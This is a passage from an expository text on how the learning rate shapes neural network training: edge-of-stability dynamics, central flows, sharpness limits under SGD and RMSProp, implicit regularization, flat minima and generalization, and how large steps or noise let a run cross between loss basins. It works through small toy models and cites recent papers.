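y ← y + η(2 − ½x²)

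z ← z + η

With η = 0.1, the sharpness y rises by 0.2 per step while x is close to zero. Once y passes 20, any small x starts to grow, changing sign at each step. When x reaches 3 or −3, y falls by 0.25 per step. The rise and fall balance when x jumps between 2 and −2 while y stays at 20. A run can stay in this state indefinitely, and the loss still falls by 0.1 per step because z keeps increasing. A real run usually cycles around the balance point without settling on it.

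### The central flow

The individual oscillations are hard to predict, especially when several eigenvalues are at the threshold and the motion becomes chaotic. The central flow is a smooth path that follows the average position of the weights over many oscillations. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, averaging the expansion above removes the term with x and leaves

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

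where σ² is the average of x², and one unit of t corresponds to one step. The first term alone would be gradient flow. The second is a penalty on sharpness, which the oscillations create without anyone having put it in the loss.

We still need the value of σ². The derivation takes it from the observation that sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value makes the penalty exactly cancel progressive sharpening:

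σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖²

In the three-weight example this gives σ² = 4, which matches the jumps between 2 and −2. The flow also predicts that being on the valley walls adds σ²/η to the loss, or 40 in the example. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix describing the oscillations in all of those directions replaces σ². When none are, the penalty is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

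Geometrically, the central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When it reaches the boundary, it loses the part of its motion that would take it outside and moves along the boundary. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of travel and the size of the region.

Earlier, when the sharpness was below the threshold, changing a small η changed how fast the weights moved but hardly affected where they went. The three-weight example shows how this stops being true. Each path in the table starts on the valley floor at y = 10 and z = 0 and covers the same training time, τ = 20.

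| Path | Steps | Final sharpness y | Final z | Loss on the valley floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | – | 50 | 20 | −120 |
| Central flow, η = 0.05 | 400 | 40 | 20 | −100 |
| Central flow, η = 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 20 | −60 |

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* compares these predictions with real training runs. In the Vision Transformer, the distance between gradient descent and the central flow stayed small, while the distance to gradient flow kept growing after the run reached the threshold. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillations along each direction, even though the oscillations looked erratic. Its predictions of the smoothed loss curve were also accurate across several architectures and learning rates.

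The derivation is informal, however, and its accuracy declines as the learning rate gets very large. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate, and so can terms beyond third order, whose small errors build up over a long run. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The central flow also assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every step. It takes the limit on sharpness from observation, so it can't by itself explain why the limit holds. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved a closely related result, but under conditions that allow only one eigenvalue near the threshold.

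### Overshoots and loss spikes

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas in a real run the sharpness first overshoots. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, proposes a model that keeps this detail. It has one equation each for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The equation for the size x is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so the oscillation grows only while the sharpness is above the threshold. In this equation, one gradient descent step takes a time η. Suppose that η = 0.02, the sharpness is steady at 110 and x starts at 0.001. The threshold is 100, so x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and needs about 38 steps to reach 1. In the meantime, nothing holds the sharpness back. Marion compared the model with full-batch training of four kinds of network on small parts of CIFAR-10, and it reproduced both the overshoot and the damped oscillation that follows.

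The model may also explain the spike in loss that often comes with the overshoot. When x suddenly becomes large, the path of the centre bends sharply, and steps of length η are too coarse to follow it. In a test on a three-layer network with 400 images, Marion divided each step of the model into eight smaller ones. The spike disappeared, but the sharpness still settled at the threshold. Starting from a larger x also reduced the spike, so adding a little noise along the top eigenvector might stabilise real training, though Marion hasn't tested this at scale.

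Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, explain how such models fit together. Training at the edge of stability has three time scales: the weights switch sides of a centre at every step, the size of this oscillation rises and falls over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. The central flow averages over the first two. Their rod flow, which treats two consecutive points as the ends of a rod, averages only over the first and so keeps the overshoot. Marion had criticised an earlier rod flow for failing at the onset of oscillation. The new version corrects an error in the earlier one and tracks the transition in Regis and Chewi's experiments.

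### Random batches

With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, and at a lower level for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, settles at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Each SGD step follows the gradient of one batch, so this is the average curvature along the steps SGD takes.

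Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full sharpness stays lower. In full-batch training, the oscillation dies away whenever the sharpness is below the threshold. Gradient noise keeps knocking the weights off the valley floor, so x² stays above zero and the push towards lower sharpness acts all the time. It therefore balances progressive sharpening at a lower level. They estimate the gap below 2/η as

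ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

where α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, β is the squared length of the part of ∇S at right angles to u, and σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along u.

In the three-weight example, α is 2 and β is 1. With η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 80, the gap is 1, so the sharpness settles at about 19 instead of 20. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance and lowers the sharpness to about 18. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on several image networks. The derivation approximates the oscillation and the sharpness as statistically independent. The theorem covers a limited number of steps with one eigenvalue near the threshold.

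For SGD, a sharpness below 2/η doesn't mean the learning rate is small enough for gradient flow to describe training well, because the run may already be at SGD's own edge of stability.

### Adaptive optimizers

Adam and similar optimizers can stay stable by shortening their steps as well as by moving to flatter regions of the loss. *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows* (Damian, 2026) explains this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp gives each weight a step size of η/√v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. It is stable while the largest eigenvalue of the effective Hessian, which is the Hessian multiplied by these step sizes, stays below 2.

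This eigenvalue rises through progressive sharpening and also because gradients shrink during training, which reduces v and lengthens the steps. When it passes 2, the oscillations produce large gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps, while the third-order effect lowers the curvature. The central flow for RMSProp matches training runs on several architectures, including a Transformer. According to this flow, the optimizer takes steps close to the largest stable size and also drifts towards regions where larger steps are stable.

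The step-size mechanism can prevent divergence without any change in curvature. Consider RMSProp on the parabola ½Sx², jumping between x and −x. The gradient always has size S|x|, so √v is also S|x|. To avoid dividing by zero, RMSProp adds a small constant ε to √v, which makes the length of each step ηS|x|/(S|x| + ε). This must equal 2|x|, so

|x| = η/2 − ε/S

A repeating jump of this kind exists only if η is above 2ε/S. For S = 10 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁸, that threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁹, far below normal learning rates. With η = 0.001, the run jumps between about 0.0005 and −0.0005.

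*The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for bowl-shaped quadratic losses with any number of weights. Above η = 2ε/S, where S is now the largest curvature, the minimum is unstable, and runs that start arbitrarily close to it can move away. But every run, wherever it starts, eventually stays within a distance of the minimum proportional to η. Inside that region it may alternate between two points, circle around or move chaotically. Plain gradient descent above its own threshold would diverge on the same loss. On quadratic losses, a learning rate too high for RMSProp to converge therefore limits how close it gets to the minimum, and lowering the rate later brings it closer.

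### What the oscillations do to the features

With squared error, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, so a drop in sharpness is also a change in the kernel. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked whether the kernel also changes direction. Let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples, and y the list of targets. They measured the alignment

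yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

with the Frobenius norm for K. When alignment is high, the kernel's strongest directions point towards the targets, so gradient descent quickly learns the part of the output that matters most for the task.

They trained networks from the same starting point at different learning rates, stopping each at about the same loss. Higher rates gave higher final alignment across several architectures. They then looked at when the alignment changed. The table shows part of one run, in which a four-layer network learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.1.

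| Steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | Falling | +0.0086 | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | Rising | +0.0065 | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | Falling | +0.0287 | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | Rising | −0.0210 | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | Falling | +0.0195 | +0.0065 |

The sharpness fell during only 12 of these 48 steps, but those 12 steps produced more than the entire net gain. A Vision Transformer showed the same pattern.

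Timing alone doesn't prove that falling sharpness causes better alignment, but Jiang and colleagues give two further reasons to think it contributes. They derive the effect for a two-layer linear network, and they find that adding the central flow's sharpness penalty to gradient flow also raises alignment. If they are right, a high learning rate changes what the network's features respond to, which can't happen in a lazy network at any learning rate.

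### Which sense of "local" fails

Every update at the edge of stability still uses only the slope at the current point. In the three-weight example, the slope on the valley floor always points towards larger y, even when y is at the threshold, and does not show that the walls are too steep. At x = 2 and x = −2, the slope along y is zero. Gradient descent stops moving into the steeper part of the valley because its overshoots take it up the walls, where the gradient reflects how the curvature changes.

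When the learning rate is too large, the slope no longer reliably predicts how a step will change the loss. At x = 2 and y = 20, with η = 0.1, the slope predicts that the loss will fall by about 160, but it falls by only 0.1 because nearly all of the step is movement across the valley to the other wall. Over many steps, gradient flow also becomes a poor approximation to gradient descent, since it would follow the valley floor into regions where gradient descent with this learning rate cannot stay for long.

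The argument that training can't cross high loss relied on gradient flow, whose loss never rises, but the loss of a real run at the edge of stability often rises. Most of these rises come from climbing the valley walls and don't show that the run has crossed into another valley. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* proves that the loss never rises along the central flow either. So wherever the central flow is accurate, the average path can't climb over a ridge. A catapult or a large spike is a better candidate for a crossing, because the central flow is least reliable there.

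The learning rate does restrict reach in another way, because full-batch gradient descent can't normally settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η, even if a downhill path leads to it. Doubling the learning rate halves this limit and rules out more of the minima that gradient flow could reach from the same start.

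## Does the learning rate change which solution is found?

A large network usually has many solutions that fit its training data, so two runs that start from the same weights but use different learning rates can fit the data equally well and still end at different weights.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. Let the output be ab and the target 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss. The sharpness there is a² + b². It is lowest at (1, 1), where it is 2, and rises without limit towards either end of the curve.

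### Which minima a learning rate excludes

Full-batch gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η, unless a run lands exactly on it. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, cite a theorem that rules out settling at such a minimum from almost every starting point, under mild conditions on the loss.

In the two-weight model, η = 0.5 gives a limit of 4, which excludes every positive solution with a above 1.93 or below 0.52. At η = 1 only (1, 1) is left, and at larger learning rates gradient descent can't settle anywhere on the curve. The table shows five runs starting from a = 2 and b = 0.1.

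| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Final a | Final b | Final sharpness | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | – | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.03 | 0.49 | 4.37 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 3.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 2.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.02 | 1.24 |

With a learning rate above 0.45, gradient descent can't settle at the solution that gradient flow reaches. The runs at 0.5 and 0.6 overshot the curve several times and settled at flatter points farther from the start. Both ended well below the limit, which rules out some stopping points but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones a run reaches.

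All five runs end with the same product ab, so they compute the same output. A user would therefore not always notice a difference between models with different weights. That depends on whether solutions that fit the training data also give the same outputs on new inputs.

Random batches also raise the average loss around a minimum, and the increase grows gradually with curvature. A tutorial by RBC Borealis derives the average extra loss from SGD's bouncing around a minimum as η/(4B) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, where B is the number of examples in a batch. For η = 0.1 and B = 32, an eigenvalue sum of 1,000 adds about 0.78 to the loss, and a sum of 100 adds about 0.08. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped minimum and noise that matches its curvature, and it doesn't show that SGD will leave sharp minima.

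### The correction for finite steps

At η = 0.2 and η = 0.4, gradient flow's solution was stable, and yet gradient descent ended at a slightly flatter one. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, explain this by comparing one step of gradient descent with gradient flow over the same time η. The slope changes along the way, so the flow ends at approximately

w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

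whereas gradient descent ends at w − η∇L. The step therefore differs from the flow by −½η²H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², we can account for the difference by letting the flow descend a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

As η gets smaller, the gap between a single step and the original flow shrinks like η², while the gap between that step and the flow on the modified loss shrinks like η³.

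The extra term penalizes steep slopes. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the zero-loss solutions, but it changes the route to them. In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant throughout training. A step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which brings the weights closer in size and leads to a flatter solution. Nearly all of this effect occurs early, while the error ab − 1 is still large.

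Barrett and Dherin's penalty exists only relative to gradient flow and does not appear in the update itself. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a known case for a method of measuring hidden penalties, and points out that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would give a difference of exactly zero.

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5 and compared them at their highest test accuracy. Larger rates led to smaller gradients, higher test accuracy and more resistance to random changes in the weights. A higher learning rate changes many things at once, so they also tested a penalty on steep slopes directly by adding it to the loss. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. Penalising steep slopes can therefore help, though an explicit penalty can be much stronger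 than the one that finite steps produce.

The correction breaks down when η is large. The parabola with curvature S = 10 shows why:

| η | One gradient descent step multiplies x by | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.15 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.21 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The modified flow can't cross the minimum, so it can't oscillate. At η = 0.21 it predicts very fast convergence, but gradient descent diverges. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* found the same weakness in tests on neural networks. The modified flow was slightly better than gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

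Barrett and Dherin also stress that their penalty doesn't help training escape local minima. Every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss, so a run stays in its basin as long as the approximation holds, and any jump out of the basin must have another explanation.

### Drifting along a surface of solutions

Oscillation can also push the weights towards lower sharpness among solutions that fit the data equally well. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, prove this for models trained with squared error, near the flattest of these solutions. The oscillation moves the weights along the surface of solutions towards flatter points, while the weights' distance from the surface shrinks in every direction except the sharpest.

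This drift lasts only as long as the oscillation. Where it stops depends on S*, the lowest sharpness among nearby solutions. If η is below 2/S*, the oscillation dies out before the run reaches the flattest solutions. If η equals 2/S*, the run approaches them slowly. If η is slightly higher, the run ends up jumping between two points on either side of them. In the two-weight model S* is 2, so the boundary is η = 1.

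Earlier proofs of this kind covered only a single training example with one output. MacDonald and Vidal allow any number of examples, if the model has enough weights to fit them all. They show that their conditions hold for products of several matrices, but not for ordinary nonlinear networks. The results apply only to runs that are already close to the flattest solutions.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example where this drift changes how a network is organised. The network sums the outputs of H parallel paths, each with L linear layers. When it has to learn a single feature of strength σ, the paths can share that feature in any proportion. Under gradient flow, a path that starts slightly stronger grows faster, so it ends up carrying the whole feature while the others stay near zero. The sharpness of this solution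 is Lσ^(2−2/L). Sharing the feature equally multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1), which is less than 1 when each path has more than two layers.

For two paths of 20 layers and σ = 1, the sharpness is 20 if one path carries the whole feature and 10.7 if they share it equally. Gradient descent can therefore settle on the single-path solution only if η is below 2/20 = 0.1. At a higher rate, one path still takes over at first. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the output oscillates and strength moves from the dominant path to the other until the solution is flat enough. With η = 0.15, the stronger path can carry at most about 77% of the feature. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two paths.

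The network's overall output is the same in every case, so a test of its accuracy would not show that its internal structure differs. Deleting the dominant path would remove the whole feature after training at a low learning rate, but only part of it after training at a high one.

### What changes in trained networks

Matveev and colleagues measured how the endpoint of training depends on the learning rate η in a wide range of small networks. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each setting, they fixed the starting weights, calculated gradient flow accurately, and then ran full-batch gradient descent at 20 or more learning rates, stopping each run at the same training loss.

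The results differed above and below a critical learning rate of about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on its way to the target. If that sharpness is 100, the critical rate is about 0.02.

| | Below the critical rate | Above the critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final sharpness | Nearly constant | Falls, roughly as 2/η |
| Size of the final weights | Nearly constant | Grows |
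| Distance from the start | Nearly constant | Grows |

Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. A higher learning rate takes the weights farther from the start even when every run stops at the same training loss, so the extra distance can't be explained by faster runs getting further through training. The size of the weights also rose smoothly during training while the sharpness oscillated, so the bouncing didn't cause the growth either.

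Below the critical learning rate, sharpness and distance travelled were constant across learning rates, but the runs still ended at different weights. Matveev and colleagues measured how far each endpoint was from gradient flow's endpoint, and the gap was already substantial at low rates.

The pattern held for convolutional networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, and mostly for SGD, but there were exceptions. When the network was made wider but not deeper, the weights trained on MNIST no longer grew with η, and starting weights ten times the usual size reversed the trend. With cross-entropy, the sharpness rose to 2/η during training but had fallen below it by the end.

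Test error never reached its lowest value at the small learning rates. Matveev and colleagues list 48 combinations of network, data, loss and stopping point. In 18 of them the test loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate rate, in another 18 it was not, and 12 were hard to classify. Whenever one end of the range was clearly best, it was the high end. Many of the combinations differ only slightly, so these aren't 48 independent results, but they are evidence against the idea that gradient flow finds the best solution.

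To explain why an intermediate rate can be best, the paper analyses a model that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. The true rule is x₁ + x₂ plus some noise, and the only training example is x = (0.5, 3) with target 1. A whole curve of weights fits this example exactly. From a tiny starting point, gradient flow ends near the solution with the smallest weights, and larger learning rates end at flatter ones. Three solutions on the curve compare as follows:

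| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | Sharpness | Highest stable η | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Best on new data | 0.86 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Flattest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

The solution with the smallest weights does not use x₁, and the flattest solution does not use x₂. Raising η from 0.17 to 0.26 moves the endpoint towards a mixture of the two, which is closer to the truth, but raising it further moves the endpoint past the best mixture. These solutions make different predictions on new inputs, unlike those in the two-weight model, so the learning rate changes the function that training finds.

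### Changing the order of learning

A high learning rate early in training can also affect the result by changing what the network learns first, without any limit on sharpness. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, study this in a two-layer network trained with noisy gradients. Their artificial data contain two kinds of pattern. One is easy to fit but noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The other is clean but hard to fit, because it consists of three almost identical inputs, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other, so no straight boundary can separate the classes.

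Some examples contain both patterns. With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the clean pattern and can then classify those examples without the noisy one. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so the network has fewer examples from which to learn the noisy pattern and learns it badly. With a large rate, the weights are too noisy for the network to pick out the fine distinction that the clean pattern depends on. It learns the noisy pattern first, from all the examples that contain it, and learns the clean one after the rate falls.

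Li, Wei and Ma found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 after adding a small, easily memorised patch to some of the images. Networks that started with a small learning rate relied on the patch early on and did worse on unmodified images. Networks that started with a large rate did not use the patch until the rate was lowered. In both settings the two runs can end at the same learning rate, so a limit of 2/η at the end of training could not distinguish them.

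### Is a flatter solution a better one?

Many researchers have taken the success of large learning rates as evidence that flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on new data. The usual intuition is that if small changes in the weights hardly affect the training loss, the solution doesn't depend on fine details of the training set.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that a minimum can be made as sharp as one likes without changing what the network computes. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but their sharpness is 2 and 100. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 has the same effect. Since the original and rescaled networks make identical predictions, sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

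The objection undermines the inference that a flat solution will do well on new data. It doesn't affect the exclusion argument, because gradient descent operates on the actual weights, and any learning rate above 0.02 prevents it from settling at (10, 0.1).

One reply is to use a measure that rescaling doesn't change. Matveev and colleagues tried several, including adaptive sharpness, which measures changes relative to the size of each weight, and these also fell as the learning rate rose. But according to their review, even adaptive sharpness correlates little with test performance, and in various cases the sharper minima do better. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger learning rates lowered sharpness at every batch size, but that the gain in test accuracy sometimes disappeared at large batch sizes. If flatness caused the gain, test accuracy should have improved wherever sharpness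 fell.

Two small examples from Matveev and colleagues suggest that whether flatter solutions generalise better depends on the task. In the regression example above, the flattest of the three solutions had the highest test loss. In their classification example, one class is the centre of a sphere and the other consists of points on its surface. The classifier is trained on the centre and a single surface point. Small learning rates favour the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between these two points. In many dimensions, almost all other surface points lie nearly at right angles to the training point, so they fall on the same side of this boundary as the centre and are misclassified. The flattest classifier puts the boundary through the centre and misclassifies about half of them.

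Flat solutions may also perform well because of some other property they share. Ding and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for one kind of matrix problem, the flattest solutions are close to the simplest ones, as measured by the sum of the matrix's singular values. Simplicity could then explain their good performance. The evidence that the learning rate affects test error is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing sharpness.

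The learning rate affects test performance even when the amount of training is held constant. RBC Borealis presents an experiment on MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset, in which each run took 6,000/η steps at learning rate η, so the product of learning rate and number of steps was the same for every run. The highest rates still gave the best test performance.

### Training that doesn't repeat data

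All of these results on test error come from training with many passes over a limited dataset. Language-model pretraining mostly uses each piece of text once, so the model has little opportunity to memorise examples, and its performance on the next batch is nearly the same as its performance on new data.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared training on repeated data with training on data that did not repeat. They trained image networks and GPT-2-small, an early language model, with different batch sizes, and measured progress per step. On repeated data, networks trained with small batches learned more slowly at first but often reached a lower test loss eventually. When the data did not repeat, large batches gave better results throughout, and the noise from small batches was no longer an advantage.

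This could be because noisy training leads to a different and worse kind of solution. Or noisy training might follow roughly the same path as noiseless gradient descent (the paper's "golden path"), with a higher loss only because the noise keeps pushing it off. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues started runs with small batches and switched to large ones partway through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used large batches from the beginning. If the noisy run had been heading for a worse solution, reducing the noise should not have brought it back so quickly. Lowering the learning rate in a valley produces a similar drop.

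Models with the same loss could still make different predictions, so they also compared predictions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two words probabilities of 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.2. Soon after they raised the language model's batch size from 64 to 512, its predictions differed from those of a large-batch model with the same loss by about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random starts differed from each other.

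This is good evidence that noise doesn't send single-pass training to a different kind of solution, but weaker evidence about the learning rate, because these experiments varied the batch size. A higher learning rate increases the effect of noise, and that part of its influence should disappear in the same way. But noiseless gradient descent also depends on η once it reaches the edge of stability, so each learning rate may have its own golden path. The paper's supporting theorem, that SGD on a quadratic loss follows gradient descent on average, also compares runs with the same learning-rate schedule.

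Other training choices can still matter when data don't repeat. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay improved the results of single-pass training, even though there was no overfitting to prevent. They also don't claim that the golden path applies to the weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, or with different neurons inactive, so runs with nearly the same predictions can still end far apart in weight space.

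## Can training cross from one basin to another?

The two-weight model, with its output ab and target 1, has a continuous curve of solutions, so a run can slide from one to another without meeting a ridge. A loss with one weight and two equally good minima is a harder case:

L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)²

The loss is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump of height 0.25 between them at x = 0. Its slope is x³ − x. Suppose training starts at x = 2, where the loss is 2.25 and the slope is 6.

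| Learning rate η | First steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 → 1.4 → 1.27 → 1.19 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 → −0.4 → −0.53 → −0.69 | Settles at −1 |
| 0.62 | 2 → −1.72 → 0.37 → 0.57 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 → −2.2 → 3.7 → −29.5 | Diverges |

Gradient flow from x = 2 ends at x = 1. Noiseless gradient descent crosses the hump once at η = 0.4 and twice at η = 0.62. At η = 0.4 the loss falls at every step, so a record of the loss would not show the crossing.

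Leaving a minimum that a run has reached is much harder. The slope near x = 1 is close to zero, so the steps stay tiny unless the minimum is unstable. The curvature there is 2, so it is unstable only if η is above 1. Even then, the run may stay on the same side. With η = 1.1, for example, a run that starts at 1.01 ends up jumping between 0.81 and 1.12. A run that starts near x = 1 can cross only if η is above about 1.6. With η = 1.8, the run goes from 1.01 to 0.97, 1.07, 0.81, 1.31 and then −0.40. If we then lower η to 0.4, it settles at −1.

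So a run can easily jump the hump from high up, where the slope is steep, but from the bottom it needs a learning rate about five times as large.

### Crossing with long steps

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) prove in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* that, for some losses, gradient descent with a large learning rate escapes a bad minimum and reaches a good one from almost every starting point. These losses slope towards one main minimum everywhere except in a small, sharp pit. An example is a wide bowl with curvature 1 that has a narrow pit with curvature 10 far from the main minimum. With η = 0.05, each step inside the pit halves the distance to the pit's lowest point, so a run that enters the pit stays there. With η = 0.5, each step inside the pit lands on the opposite side of that point, four times as far away, so the run soon leaves. In the rest of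 the bowl, each step with η = 0.5 halves the distance to the main minimum.

The theorem applies only if the pit is small, much sharper than its surroundings and far enough from the main minimum. Escape depends on the pit's curvature, not its loss, so a large learning rate would also throw a run out of a sharp pit that contained the best solution.

Mohtashami and colleagues looked for such an escape in a real network. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, to bring it close to a minimum that small steps would find. They then continued with full-batch gradient descent at either 0.001 or 0.01. At 0.01, the loss rose sharply and the weights began moving in a different direction, which they continued to follow even after the rate returned to 0.001 at step 400. The run clearly left the path that small steps would have followed. But they didn't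 measure the loss between the two paths, so the spike could also have been a catapult that moved the weights to a flatter part of the same valley.

Long steps may also miss a bad region altogether, and another result limits the chance of landing in one. For a run with N weights, a random start and a small enough learning rate, the chance of landing in the region within T steps is at most 2^((T+1)N) times the region's volume divided by the volume of possible starting points. This limit is useful only if the region is more than 2^(T+1) times narrower than the starting volume in a typical direction, or about 2,000 times for ten steps. A companion theorem makes the limit independent of T, under stronger assumptions about the rest of the landscape.

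Long steps can also carry a run over many small barriers. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, study losses that add fine ripples to a smooth large-scale shape. One of their examples is the double well above, tilted slightly so that the left minimum is lower, with ripples about 0.02 high. The ripples are so narrow that their slopes are steeper than the hump's. With a very small learning rate, the run gets stuck in the first ripple that blocks its way. With a larger one, its steps are longer than a ripple, so each step lands at an unpredictable place on some ripple and gets a push to the left or right, which makes the run look random even though it follows fixed rules.

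Kong and Tao prove that in one dimension such runs are chaotic if the ripples are fine enough. They also estimate how much time a run spends at each point in the long term. If L₀ is the loss without the ripples and σ² is the variance of their slope, the share of time near x is roughly proportional to

e^(−2L₀(x)/(ησ²))

For the tilted double well, the minima differ in height by about 0.25 and σ² is 1.5. According to the formula, with η = 0.1 the run is about 28 times as likely to be near the bottom of the lower well as the higher one. Kong and Tao prove the formula only for bowl-shaped L₀ and use simulations to support it for other shapes. They warn that the run can always escape the ripples but only sometimes the larger wells.

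They saw similar behaviour in a network with 16 hidden neurons that predicts the noise of aircraft wings. Training settled at a minimum with η = 0.0005 and kept wandering with η = 0.02. It is unclear how closely the landscapes of large networks resemble a smooth shape with ripples. But chaos doesn't require ripples, and Loh and colleagues point to a proof by Liang and Montúfar that gradient descent on some matrix problems can be chaotic, with fractal boundaries between the starting points that converge and those that don't.

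### Crossing with noise

Random batches push the weights around in much the same way, and Kong and Tao's formula has the same form for SGD, with σ² as the variance of the gradient noise. In the double well without the tilt, the climb from x = 1 to the hump has a maximum slope of 0.385. If the noise never exceeds that, a run with a small learning rate can never leave the well, because every step from the steepest point goes back downhill.

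Stronger noise makes crossing possible but rare. According to the formula, a run with σ = 1 and η = 0.1 is at the top of the hump about 1/150 as often as at the bottom of a well. With η = 0.05, this falls to 1/22,000. Halving the learning rate squares the fraction, so with the same noise, a run that regularly crosses a barrier at a high learning rate may never cross it at a low one.

This makes it hard to tell whether a high learning rate helps through its long steps or through the extra noise. Mohtashami and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a ResNet-18 at η = 0.001 but using every batch ten times in a row. Ten small steps on the same batch add up to roughly the same random push as one step at η = 0.01. Repeating batches gave better results than ordinary training at 0.001 but worse results than training at 0.01, even though the 0.001 runs took ten times as many steps. Noise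 therefore accounts for part of the benefit but probably not all of it. The experiment measured the quality of the final model, not whether any of the runs crossed a barrier.

### The smoothed loss

Another way to understand noisy training is that it descends a blurred version of the landscape. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, derive this by splitting each SGD step in two. Let y be the point that the step would reach without noise, and ηω the random displacement that noise adds. The weights are then at y − ηω, and the next step uses the slope there. Averaged over the noise, the next y is

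y − η∇E[L(y − ηω)]

where E means the average over ω. This is a gradient descent step on a smoothed loss, whose value at y is the average of L over the places where the noise might have put the weights. Dips much narrower than the noise mostly disappear from it, while wide valleys remain.

For the double well we can calculate the smoothed loss exactly. If the random displacement has standard deviation s and is equally likely in both directions, smoothing moves the minima to ±√(1 − 3s²) and lowers the hump's height to ¼(1 − 3s²)². With s = 0.3, the height falls from 0.25 to 0.13. Once s reaches 0.58, the hump is gone and the smoothed loss has a single minimum at x = 0, the top of the original hump. So strong smoothing removes the barrier but leads the run to a point where the original loss is high. The run reaches a good solution only when the learning rate falls, and which one it reaches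 depends on where it is at that moment.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the smoothed slope always points sufficiently towards some target, SGD gets close to the target with probability at least one half and then stays nearby for a long time. The learning rate must be large enough to smooth away the bad minima but small enough that the steps don't overshoot.

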